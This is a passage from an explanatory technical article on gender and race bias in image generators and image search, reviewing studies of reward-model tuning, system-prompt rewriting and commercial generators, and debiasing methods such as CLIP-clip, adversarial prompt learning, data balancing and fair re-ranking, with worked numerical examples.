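Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of drawing a man by exp(reward gap / b). If the generator starts at 60% men, the starting odds are 1.5. With a reward gap of 0.2 and b = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2) = 7.4, so the new odds are 11.1, or about 92% men.

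| Penalty strength b | Men after tuning |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

Without a penalty, any gap in favour of men would lead to 100% men. The size of the gap would not matter, just as it doesn't when sorting by score.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested real reward models on sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person. The models tended to score men higher for mostly male occupations and women higher for mostly female ones. However, they also scored men higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, with no similar exception in favour of women for mostly male jobs. The gender gaps were smaller when the pictures included a uniform or a workplace, perhaps because these gave the models other evidence of the job.

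The researchers also tested what happens when such scores are used to improve a picture. They left three generators unchanged and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the score. First, they searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt "a photo of a doctor". Then they optimised that noise with the same prompt and checked whether the doctor's apparent race or gender had changed.

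Optimisation often changed the apparent race or gender of the person in the picture. Of the pictures that did not start with a White person, 89.2% ended with one after optimisation with HPS, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward, another model of human preferences, and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that started with a White person almost always still showed one afterwards. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

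These figures may overstate what a normal user would see. The researchers chose starting noise that produced people the generators rarely draw, so almost any change might have moved the pictures back towards the usual result. But when they lowered the score instead of raising it, people who were not White mostly stayed that way, which suggests that the scores pushed towards White people. The classifier also used CLIP embeddings, and some of the reward models were built on CLIP, so part of the change could be in how the classifier labels the pictures rather than in the pictures themselves. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not tune the generators, so their percentages can't be put into the formula above.

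In another test, the prompts specified the person's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimisation with PickScore, a third model of human preferences, increased the share of pictures that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, a change that would not show up in an audit that only counted how many women appeared in the pictures.

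The best evidence on tuning comes from video generators. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender bias from people's choices to the reward model and then to the tuned generator. They looked at cases in two datasets where someone had chosen between a picture of a man and one of a woman doing the same thing. People preferred the men for 18 of 26 activities, such as baking or riding, in one dataset, and the women for 11 of 18 in the other.

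The researchers then tuned the same video generator with three reward models and compared the results. The prompts named an ethnicity and an activity but no gender. The table gives the reward gap in standard deviations of the score, and a positive gap means that the reward model scores men higher.

| Reward model | Reward gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
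| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |

The share of men moved in the direction of the reward gap each time, but the size of the change does not fit the simple formula. Tuning with HPSv2.0, which has by far the largest gap, multiplied the odds of a man by only 2.4, while tuning with HPSv2.1, which has the smallest, divided them by almost 6. This may be partly because the researchers measured the gaps on still pictures from another generator, and those gaps may differ from the ones on the videos used in tuning.

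Three reward models differ in many ways besides gender preference, so Cai and colleagues also trained two of their own on the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. The researchers always labelled the man as the better choice when training the first model, and the woman when training the second. Tuning with the first model increased men's share of the videos from 90% to 98%, and tuning with the second reduced it to 65%. Since only the labels differed, this is strong evidence that a reward model's preferences can change who appears in the output. The starting point also matters a lot, because most of the people were still men after tuning with the model that favoured women.

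Their results for ethnicity are harder to use. Some reported scores are below the lowest value the stated formula allows, so converting them into shares of each group isn't safe.

### Text the user does not see

Older generators turn a prompt directly into numbers with a text encoder such as CLIP's. Many newer ones first pass it through a large language model. The developer often adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) prints the default instructions for four such generators. None of the four sets of instructions mentions gender or race. Qwen-Image's instructions, for example, are to give details such as colour, shape, texture and the position of objects.

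Asking a language model to add detail to a prompt can still lead it to choose a gender. When the researchers had a language model expand short prompts, "a cab driver" became a man with a weathered face and a leather jacket, and "a home health aide" became a professional woman in her late forties. The expanded prompts specify a gender, so a generator that follows instructions well will draw a man for the first and a woman for the second, whatever the starting noise.

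Such a rewriting step can repeat or exaggerate the language model's biases. Suppose the choice depends on one word, and the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. If the system picks a word at random with these probabilities for each picture, 60% of the drivers will be men, but if it always picks the more likely word, all of them will be. Many systems fall between these extremes because they use a setting called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T before choosing. At T = 0.5, the split becomes 69 to 31. A system that writes one expansion and uses it for four pictures will show four people of the same gender, even if it chose the word at random.

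Park and colleagues gave 1,024 prompts to eight generators and made ten pictures for each. Their bias score is 0 when all groups have equal shares and 1 at the greatest possible imbalance. The four generators that use language models scored higher on average than the four that don't. But the two groups also differ in training data and design, and the ranking depends partly on which AI model labels the pictures. With GPT-4o as the judge, for example, FLUX.1 Kontext, which doesn't use a language model, scored 0.886, while SANA 1.5, which does, scored 0.859.

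A cleaner test is to remove the system prompt and leave the rest of the generator unchanged. This lowered the average score only from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA. SANA's score for gender alone rose slightly. The system prompt therefore seems to explain little of the skew in these two generators, even though it made the text inside the system more gendered.

The researchers also turned that internal text back into words and compared it with the pictures. The two matched on the person's demographic attributes 64% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would match by chance. If 80% of the texts and 80% of the pictures were male, and the two were unrelated, they would still match on gender 68% of the time.

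Better instructions had a larger effect than removing the old ones. FairPro, the researchers' method, has the language model look for stereotypes that a particular prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. The average score fell to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA. In a separate comparison on short job prompts, a fixed fairness instruction made both generators slightly more skewed, so adding a general sentence about diversity isn't enough.

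Specifying one attribute in a prompt can also make the images less varied in others. Park and colleagues found that "a female civil engineer" often produced White women with blonde hair, although the prompt specified neither race nor hair color. An auditor who corrects the gender balance by adding words to the prompt should therefore recheck race and age.

### Two commercial generators with opposite defaults

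Outsiders can usually study only the output of the commercial systems that most people use. Balestri tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available on 28 January 2026, generating 3,200 pictures from four phrases that mean roughly "a person". A classifier labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's pictures as women and 70.6% of those in GPT's as men.

| Phrase | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
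|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

Both generators were far from balanced, but an auditor who combined all 3,200 pictures would find 61.5% women and might conclude that the skew was mild.

The classifier labelled nearly everyone as White, including 95.9% of the people from Gemini and 96.9% of those from GPT. It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 pictures as Black or Asian. Measured skin tone differed more between the two generators. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures had skin in the two middle types of the Fitzpatrick scale, compared with about 6% of GPT's, though make-up may account for some of the difference. Both generators drew young adults, with an average apparent age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT.

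The generators' opposite skews show that at least one company's choices matter, whether it selected different training pictures or changed the result in a later step. A common explanation for skewed generators is that the internet contains more pictures of men, but that alone should make two generators trained on similar internet pictures both draw mostly men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its data, while GPT stayed closer to the unfiltered internet. This is a guess, and the part about GPT does not easily explain why "someone" produced mostly women.

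Training data may still contribute to the differences between phrases. Pictures with "someone" in the caption may show more women than pictures with "human being", and a model could learn both patterns from the same collection. Guidance or an added description could then exaggerate them. The similar results for race could come from shared patterns in the training data, but also from reward models that favour White people, as HPS and ImageReward did in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests.

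*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-image-1, with four versions of Stable Diffusion on five occupations. GPT-image-1 drew 68.5% men, while the Stable Diffusion versions drew 84.5%. But the researchers had picked the five occupations on which Stable Diffusion was most skewed, so almost any other generator would probably have looked better. They also made only 20 pictures per occupation with GPT-image-1.

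An engineer with access to the whole system could test these explanations. For each phrase, the engineer would generate several hundred pictures with the normal settings, then repeat the run with one change at a time: guidance at w = 1 if the system uses it, the model from before reward tuning, or the prompt without any added text. If the share of women in Gemini's pictures fell from 94% to 60% with the earlier model, most of the skew would come from tuning. If it stayed near 94% in every run, the engineer would next examine the training pictures and their captions.

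## Changing the training data, the loss or the embeddings

When few pictures of women score above a search engine's cut-off for a good match, the scores favour men, and one remedy is to change the scores. An engineer can train the model on different data, change its loss (the error that training tries to reduce), or edit the embeddings that the trained model produces.

### How a retrieval model learns from mismatches

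A contrastive loss compares a matching image and caption with a mismatched pair. Training pulls the embeddings of the match together and pushes those of the mismatch apart, until the match scores higher by a set margin. Wang and colleagues use the triplet form, which involves a caption c, its own image v and a mismatched image ṽ:

L = max(0, γ − S(v, c) + S(ṽ, c))

S is the similarity score and γ is the margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the right image scores 0.60. A mismatched image that scores 0.50 gives a loss of 0.10, so training adjusts the model. One that scores 0.30 is more than the margin below the match, so it gives no loss and no adjustment. A second term does the same for an image and a mismatched caption. CLIP's loss uses no fixed margin and compares each caption with every image in the batch, the group of pairs used in one training step. The loss is low when the right image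 scores well above the rest.

The mismatches usually come from the same batch, so the batch's gender balance matters. If 70% of its pictures show men, a mismatch drawn at random shows a man 70% of the time. If 90% of the pictures captioned "engineer" show men, training pulls the word towards a picture of a man in 90 of every 100 matches, but pushes it away from one in only 70 of every 100 mismatches. The model therefore learns to treat a male appearance as a sign of an engineer, even without gender labels.

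### FairSample: choosing the mismatches evenly

Wang and colleagues argue that a batch with too many men leads to biased training, because most of the mismatched images then show men. Their first repair, FairSample, sorts the images in each batch into male, female and neutral. For a caption that doesn't mention gender, it draws the mismatched image from the men or the women with equal probability. For a caption such as "a woman is cooking", it chooses the mismatched image in the usual way, because the model still has to learn what "woman" means.

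Using only the new loss made the search much less accurate, so the researchers mixed it with the old one:

L = α L_fair + (1 − α) L_old

At the chosen setting, α = 0.4, Bias@10 (the average signed skew of the top ten results) fell from 0.3960 to 0.3537 on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. Women's share of the gendered pictures rose from about 30% to about 32%. With α = 1, Bias@10 fell by 22.5%, but Recall@10, the share of captions whose matching photograph appears in the top ten, fell by 10.9%.

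It isn't clear why FairSample works. In the engineer example, sampling men and women equally would reduce the push away from men from 70 to 50 in every 100 mismatches and leave the pull at 90, which should make the skew worse. That count is too simple to be a prediction because it ignores the margin, which removes easy mismatches from the loss. FairSample may also change how hard the mismatches are, because many training methods pick the highest-scoring wrong image, while FairSample draws at random within each gender. The case for the method therefore depends on the measured results, which show a small improvement on all three test sets.

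### CLIP-clip: deleting the entries that reveal gender

FairSample requires a training run, which few people can afford for a model the size of CLIP. Wang and colleagues' second repair, CLIP-clip, edits the embeddings of a finished model. For each entry V_i of the image embedding, it estimates the mutual information with the gender label G:

I(V_i; G) = Σ p(v, g) log [p(v, g) / (p(v) p(g))]

The sum runs over the possible values of the entry and the label (for a continuous entry, an integral replaces part of the sum). The sum is zero if knowing the entry doesn't help predict gender, and it grows the more the entry helps. CLIP-clip ranks the entries by this number, deletes the top 100 of about 500 from every image and query embedding, and ranks the images by the cosine similarity between their remaining entries and the query's.

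An example shows the intended effect. Suppose the query is (2, 1, 1), a man's picture is (2, 1, 1) and a woman's picture is (2, 1, −1). Only the third entry differs with gender. The man's picture scores 1.00 and the woman's scores 4 / 6 = 0.67. Without the third entry, both score 1.00.

The table compares the two repairs on Flickr30K and on 1,000-image test sets from MS-COCO, another photo collection. FairSample changes the training of SCAN, an older search model that is trained on each collection separately, so the two repairs start from different models.

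| Repair | Test set | Bias@10 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSample | Flickr30K | 0.3960 → 0.3537 | 79.1% → 77.7% |
| FairSample | MS-COCO | 0.2506 → 0.2347 | 91.0% → 90.9% |
| CLIP-clip | Flickr30K | 0.3586 → 0.2951 | 93.6% → 91.3% |
| CLIP-clip | MS-COCO | 0.2648 → 0.2057 | 88.0% → 86.0% |

CLIP-clip removed more of the skew, but on Flickr30K it raised women's share of the gendered pictures only from 32% to about 35%. FairSample's drop in accuracy looks small in the table because Recall@10 counts a search as correct if the right photograph is anywhere in the top ten. With FairSample, the share of Flickr30K captions for which SCAN ranked the right photograph first fell from 41.4% to 35.8%.

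Deleting more entries makes the search much less accurate. On MS-COCO, Recall@10 fell from 86.0% with 100 entries deleted to 34.2% with 400 deleted. The entries that reveal gender also carry other information, so CLIP-clip can't remove gender without removing some of that information too.

Wang and colleagues also tried CLIP-clip on the pictures of occupations that Kay and colleagues had collected from Google. The average difference between the scores for pictures of men and pictures of women fell by 42%, from 0.0111 to 0.0064, but the difference grew for "doctor" and "police officer".

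### Gender is spread across the embedding

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much gender information survives this kind of editing. The edit, closely related to CLIP-clip, used neutral averages to replace the 100 of 512 entries that best predicted gender. A simple linear classifier could predict a person's gender with 94.7% accuracy from the original embeddings and 94.0% from the edited ones, because the other 412 entries also contained almost all the gender information that was removed. Of the 100 replaced entries, 37 were also among the 100 that best predicted race, so replacing them risks damaging other information for little gain.

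Their alternative removes directions, each of which can combine all 512 entries. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, finds the direction u that the classifier uses, and subtracts the part of each embedding that lies along it:

v′ = v − (v · u) u

Here u has length 1. The method then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process. A classifier could identify gender 67.7% of the time after five rounds and 59.3% after ten, compared with about 50% for guessing. A final step adds the same neutral value back to every embedding, which improves accuracy slightly.

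Even a gender-blind score would reproduce an imbalance in the candidate pool, so Zhao and colleagues compare each group's share of the top 100 results with its share of the pool. In their retrieval tests, a skew of zero means the two shares are equal.

### Training against an adversary

CLIP-clip deletes information that was chosen in advance. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) instead train a second model, called an adversary, to predict gender from the similarity scores, and train the search model to make those predictions less accurate.

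One method trains CLIP against a second model, called the adversary. CLIP scores every photograph in a set of faces labelled by gender against every query, such as "a photo of a smart person". The adversary learns to predict the gender of each face from these scores alone. If men score higher for "smart", that difference helps it predict gender. Training then adjusts CLIP to make the adversary's predictions less accurate, and the two models continue to train against each other.

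Training changes only a pair of embeddings, which the system puts in front of each query like two extra words, although they need not correspond to any real ones. CLIP itself stays frozen, so an operator can keep the image embeddings it has already computed. A training run took about three hours on one graphics processor.

Fooling the adversary is easy if every picture gets the same score, but such a model is useless for search. Berg and colleagues therefore add the ordinary contrastive loss, with a weight λ, so that the learned embeddings minimise

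L = −L_adversary + λ L_contrastive

The first term rewards the adversary's mistakes, and the second rewards correct matches. The table shows why both are necessary. MaxSkew@1000 is based on the group most overrepresented in the top 1,000 results relative to its target share. It uses the logarithm of that group's actual share divided by its target share. If the target is half women and half men, a value of 0.233 means the larger group makes up about 63% of the results, and 0.113 means about 56%.

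| Version of CLIP | MaxSkew@1000 | Recall@5 on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.233 | 85.9% |
| CLIP-clip, mildest setting | 0.122 | 82.6% |
| Learned prompts, adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2% |
| Learned prompts, contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6% |
| Learned prompts, both | 0.113 | 88.5% |

The learned prompts trained with both losses had an advantage on the Flickr30K test because their contrastive training used Flickr30K pictures, so they seem to improve the search while reducing bias. Compared with a version trained the same way but without the adversary, the repair lowered recall by 2.1 percentage points. CLIP-clip's mildest setting lowered recall by 3.3 points for a similar reduction in skew, so the real gap between the two methods is small.

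The prompts were also trained on a narrow set of examples. The queries used adjectives such as "good", "criminal" and "friendly", and the pictures were cropped faces. When Berg and colleagues tested the prompts on a different set of faces, MaxSkew fell by 37%, compared with 69% on the set used in training, and a second measure of skew rose by 17%.

Zhao and colleagues later compared these repairs on neutral Flickr30K captions, using two versions of CLIP and one other image-text model, XVLM. The table gives the skew relative to the pool.

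| Model | Unchanged | CLIP-clip | Learned prompts | Removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.188 | 0.154 | 0.203 | 0.118 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.150 | 0.070 |
| XVLM | 0.236 | 0.221 | 0.236 | 0.186 |

These are averages over ten runs, and single runs typically differed from them by about 0.1, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The learned prompts had little effect on any of the three models. The comparison may be unfair to the prompts, because Zhao and colleagues reused ones that Berg's team had trained for a different version of CLIP. An operator who downloads ready-made prompts would face the same problem.

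### Balancing the training data

If the model learns its associations from the data, better data might prevent them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured the connection between data and associations in a public collection of 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. Software detected about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label, and classed 42% of them as men, 35% as women and the rest as mixed or unclear.

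The researchers took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people and calculated women's share of the pictures captioned with each word. They then checked whether a CLIP model trained on the collection scored women's or men's pictures higher for the same word. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs they used for the test. This is strong evidence that a model's associations follow its training captions, but it is correlational, because the researchers did not change the data and retrain the model.

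For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 models, some on ordinary web data and some on data they had balanced by making women and men equally common and removing the correlation between gender and occupation. Balancing reduced both representation bias, a general tendency to favour one gender when a picture gives no evidence of either, and association bias, a link between gender and particular jobs.

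Representation bias depended mostly on the last data used in training, so balanced data in the final 10% of training was enough to lower it. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data. A developer who briefly fine-tunes a finished model may therefore remove its link between cars and men, while its link between "engineer" and men remains.

Balancing gender against occupations can also miss indirect associations. A model may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. When the researchers also balanced these related words, representation bias fell further but association bias got worse, probably because the data could not meet all the conditions at once. Balancing also tended to make models worse at matching images with captions, although better-filtered data and a newer architecture seemed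 to offset this.

Removing near-duplicate pictures from the training data is a routine way to save computing time, but *FairDeDup* (2024) found that it increased the differences in how well a model served women and men. A version designed to keep pictures of under-represented groups gave fairer results with comparable accuracy.

### Have larger datasets or newer losses solved the problem?

Enlarging the training set has not reduced bias on its own. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, using the same amount of computation for each. The largest dataset helped with less common languages and cultures, but had no effect on representation bias or on the association between gender and occupation. Berg and colleagues (2022) had concluded that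 more data was associated with less bias, but the datasets they compared also came from different sources. The later study is better evidence because its smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one.

Larger datasets may teach a model more stereotypes. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, found that judgements of traits not visible in a face, such as trustworthiness, emerged only in models trained on the largest dataset.

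The source of the training data seems to affect gender skew more than its size does, but not in a consistent direction. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained with the same loss on different web data, and measured how unevenly the models attached crime-related labels to women's and men's faces. With the larger network and 400 million training pairs, the gender skew was 0.23 for CLIP and 2.18 for OpenCLIP. With the smaller network, it was 1.19 for CLIP and 0.45 for OpenCLIP. Crime labels are a poor substitute for job searches, but the reversal suggests that a result for one model may not hold for a larger version of it.

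*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models. The rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ordinary image classification, but only 0.05 on a test with several misleading cues at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently linked to accuracy for the worst-served group than model size was. This is consistent with the finding on 100 billion pairs, since a model can make fewer mistakes about a group and still associate a job with men.

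The main change to the loss has been the move from CLIP's loss, which makes the images in a batch compete for each caption, to a sigmoid loss, which treats each image-caption pair as a separate match-or-no-match decision. Google's SigLIP uses the sigmoid loss, and one large version still matched random images to "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports a representation bias of 35.5% for this version and 7.3% for a SigLIP 2 model of the same size.

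SigLIP 2 keeps the sigmoid loss, so that loss can't explain the improvement. Its developers balanced the training data with the method Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had tested. They also added other training objectives, so it's hard to attribute the improvement to the data alone, but the earlier experiments make balancing the most likely cause. The score measures how the model treats pictures of things such as cars, so a low value doesn't guarantee a balanced page of results for "engineer".

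Other work gives little reason to assume that current models are neutral. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited four multilingual models, including SigLIP 2, in ten languages and found no support for the idea that training in many languages reduces bias. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) tested newer models that write text about pictures. Three of the six models favoured one gender when captioning one set of images and the other gender when captioning a second set. Developers therefore can't assume that a gender bias measured on one collection of images will be the same on another.

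### When to choose this kind of repair

These repairs make sense when the scores cause much of the skew and the engineer controls the model or its embeddings. Someone who buys search results from another company can't make any of these repairs. The table shows what each one requires.

| Repair | What it requires | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | Training data with gender labels, and a training run | The model and every embedding |
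| FairSample | Training pairs with gender labels, and a training run | The model and every embedding |
| CLIP-clip | Embeddings, and gender labels for a sample of images | Image and query embeddings, without retraining |
| Learned prompts | The model's weights, labelled faces and a few hours of training | Query embeddings only |

An operator with billions of stored images will probably prefer to change only the queries. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) describes another such method, which needs no training or image labels. It finds gender directions by embedding phrases that name a gender, removes those directions from the query, and adjusts the result so that "male doctor" and "female doctor" have nearly the same embedding.

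That makes sense for a query that says only "doctor", but someone who types "female doctor" wants gender to affect the results. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili et al.) describes a method called SANER that edits only queries that don't mention gender. The engine then has to recognise gender in words such as "actress" and "mother" as well as in "female".

A repair that makes no such distinction can do severe damage. Zhao and colleagues put several edited text encoders into the image generator SDXL and asked for a man or a woman in a particular job. The generator drew the wrong gender 2.4% of the time when unmodified, 42.5% with the learned prompts, and 2.1% with CLIP-clip. Search may suffer less than generation, but these results justify testing queries such as "male nurse" and "female engineer" separately before using a repair.

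The same repair can also reduce skew in one model and increase it in another. In Al Sahili and colleagues' crime-label test, removing gender directions from the queries lowered the smaller CLIP model's skew from 1.19 to 0.11 but raised the larger one's from 0.23 to 1.09. An operator who upgrades to a bigger model should therefore repeat the whole evaluation.

Companies often use the same embeddings for several products, such as search, photo albums and captioning, so changing the model or the stored embeddings affects them all. One repair is enough if every product has the same unwanted association. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a model without gender information may be unable to tell "father" from "mother" in a caption, and photo albums need that distinction. With CLIP-clip, a company can store the full embeddings and leave out the 100 entries only for neutral job searches,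 though a large search engine would probably need a second index to do this quickly.

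## Re-ranking the results

Even if a repair to the embeddings removes all information about gender from the similarity scores, a page of 100 results will still show about 70 men when 70% of the suitable pictures in the pool show men. Kong and colleagues explain that if the score is independent of gender, the top of the ranking has roughly the same mix of women and men as the pool. A page with 70 men has a skew of 0.4 and is 20 women short of equal representation.

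Kong and colleagues tested the argument on Kay and colleagues' collection of Google pictures of 45 occupations. They scored the whole collection for the query "engineer", sorted it by score, split it into 100 groups of about 30 pictures and calculated each group's gender skew. With ordinary CLIP, the skew towards men rose with the score. After CLIP-clip, which deletes the embedding entries that best predict gender, the trend almost disappeared, but men still outnumbered women across the range. The other occupations followed the same pattern, and with CLIP-clip the skew of most top-100 pages was around 0.4, the same as in the whole collection.

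The argument applies most clearly when every picture in the pool fits the query. In a pool that mixes 45 jobs, scores unrelated to gender would return 70% men even for a job whose pictures mostly show women, and a search that found exactly the right pictures would need scores that are related to gender. In both cases, changing the scores cannot produce equal numbers of men and women from an unequal pool, so the engineer has to change the rule that picks pictures after the model has scored them.

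### Choosing pictures in pairs

Post-hoc Bias Mitigation, a method from Kong and colleagues, scores every picture in the pool first and balances the results afterwards. They rejected the alternative of discarding pictures of men before the search to leave equal numbers of men and women, because some of the discarded pictures would be among the best matches.

The method first predicts the gender of the person in each picture and sorts the pictures, from highest score to lowest, into three lists: men, women, and neutral pictures, which show no visible gender (cartoons, for example). It then averages the scores of the top remaining pictures of a man and a woman, and compares that average with the score of the top remaining neutral picture. If the average is higher, both pictures in the pair go on the page. Otherwise the neutral picture does. This repeats until the page is full.

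Here are eight pictures that compete for a page of five.

| Picture | Shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | a man | 0.34 |
| B | a man | 0.33 |
| C | a man | 0.32 |
| D | no visible gender | 0.31 |
| E | a man | 0.30 |
| F | a woman | 0.29 |
| G | a woman | 0.26 |
| H | no visible gender | 0.25 |

Sorting by score gives A, B, C, D and E, which is four men and a neutral picture. The pairing method takes three steps.

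| Step | Best pair left | Average | Best neutral left | Added to the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and F | 0.315 | D, 0.31 | A and F |
| 2 | B and G | 0.295 | D, 0.31 | D |
| 3 | B and G | 0.295 | H, 0.25 | B and G |

The new page has two men, two women and a neutral picture. Its average score is 0.306, compared with 0.320 for the old page.

The printed algorithm doesn't cover the case where only one place is left for a pair. If the page had room for only four pictures, one place would be left after step 2, and adding both B and G would make five. An implementer needs a rule for this, such as choosing one of the pair at random, as Kong and colleagues do for odd-sized pages in the version without neutral pictures.

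### What the balanced page costs

Kong and colleagues measured AbsBias@100 and Recall@100 on the 45 occupations. AbsBias@100 is the average skew of the top 100 results, regardless of direction, and Recall@100 is the percentage of pictures labelled relevant that reached the top 100. The zero-shot version of their method uses CLIP to predict gender from whether a picture is closer to the query with "male" or "female" in front of it, so nobody has to train a classifier.

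| Method | AbsBias@100 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.6231 | 58.3 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.3769 | 47.0 |
| Pairing, zero-shot labels | 0.0560 | 46.1 |
| Pairing, annotators' labels | 0 | 49.1 |

The more common gender made up about 81% of the average results page with CLIP, 69% with CLIP-clip and 53% with zero-shot pairing. Pairing lost about as much recall as CLIP-clip, so it is the better repair by these two measures.

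Some of the drop in recall from 58.3 comes from the relevance labels, which were based on a skewed search. A picture counted as relevant to "engineer" if it was in Google's top 100 results for that job. Across jobs, those results had an average skew of about 0.637, or roughly 82 pictures of one gender and 18 of the other. A page with 50 of each can include at most 50 + 18 = 68 of the relevant pictures, so even a perfect ranker would have a recall of about 68% once it had to balance the page.

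Part of the loss is real, however. The collection contained only these Google results, so the other 32 pictures had to come from searches for different jobs, and many probably showed the wrong job. A larger pool would contain more suitable pictures of the smaller group, but those would also be counted as mistakes under the old labels. To measure how much balancing makes the results worse for searchers, researchers should ask people to judge the pictures on the new page without telling them which method chose each one.

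How much pairing worsens the results also depends on what the searcher wants. On the Flickr30K photographs, where each caption has one matching picture, pairing lowered Recall@10 only from 93.6% to 92.6%. But the share of searches with the right photograph in first place fell from 67.2% to 41.2%, probably because a single place is filled by either the best match showing a man or the best match showing a woman, without regard to which fits better. Someone looking for one particular photograph would notice that drop, while someone browsing pictures of engineers probably wouldn't.

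### Calibrated re-ranking

Pairing always aims for equal numbers. Steck, who showed how a film viewer's smaller interests drop off a list, proposed a more flexible method that weighs relevance against closeness to a target distribution. In his case the target is the mix of genres a person has watched. For image search, it can be whichever standard the designer has chosen. The system looks for the page I that maximises

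(1 − λ) s(I) − λ Σ p(g) ln [p(g) / q̃(g)]

Here s(I) is the sum of the scores on the page, p(g) is the target share of group g, q(g) is its actual share on the page, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target matters. The sum over groups is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the page matches the target. It uses q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g), a slightly smoothed version of q(g), to prevent division by zero when a group is missing.

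Checking every possible page would take too long, so the system builds one greedily, each time adding the picture that gives the highest value. This example uses the same eight pictures, with a target of half women and half men and λ = 0.1. Neutral pictures don't count toward the shares, and picture A is already on the page.

- Adding B brings the total score to 0.67 but leaves a page of men. The divergence is 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.995) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.005) = 1.96, so the value is 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 1.96 = 0.41.
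- Adding F brings the total to only 0.63, but the divergence is zero, so the value is 0.9 × 0.63 = 0.57.

F gets the place. The system then adds B, C and D in the same way, so the page has three men, one woman and a neutral picture. The second woman, G, stays off because her picture's score of 0.26 is too far below the others. With λ = 0.5, calibration chooses the same five pictures as the pairing method.

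A fixed quota, such as two women in every four gendered pictures, guarantees the shares however much relevance is lost. Calibration lets the shares miss the target when meeting it would lose too much relevance. That protects searchers from poor matches, but it also means a group can be left off the page because of biased scores, since a low score for G may reflect the model's associations and not the picture. A quota is also easier to check, because an auditor only has to count. With calibration, the shares vary from query to query and depend on the scale of the scores. In the example, any λ above about 0.02 favours F over B, but a model whose scores were more spread out would need a higher λ.

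Steck's greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value of a closely related objective, both for the first few items and for the whole list. The divergence is also more sensitive to errors in small groups, so giving a group 1% of the results when its target is 2% counts as a larger error than giving it 49% when its target is 50%. This matters when the targets are based on the workforce in a job that few women do.

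In their survey, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found that most systems of this kind re-rank the top 100 candidates. A shorter list limits how far relevance can fall, but it leaves fewer items to choose from when trying to meet the target.

### LinkedIn's ranking of job candidates

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters uses a quota that applies at every position in the list. It ranks people rather than photographs, so someone ranked low can miss a job opportunity. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) sets the target for each gender as its share of the members who meet the recruiter's criteria. If 70% of those members are men, the list should also be 70% men, a result that Kong and colleagues treat as a failure.

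For a group with target share p, the top k candidates should include at least p × k members of the group, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. With a target of 40% women, at least one of the first three candidates must be a woman, two of the first five and four of the first ten. At each position, if any groups are about to fall below their minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

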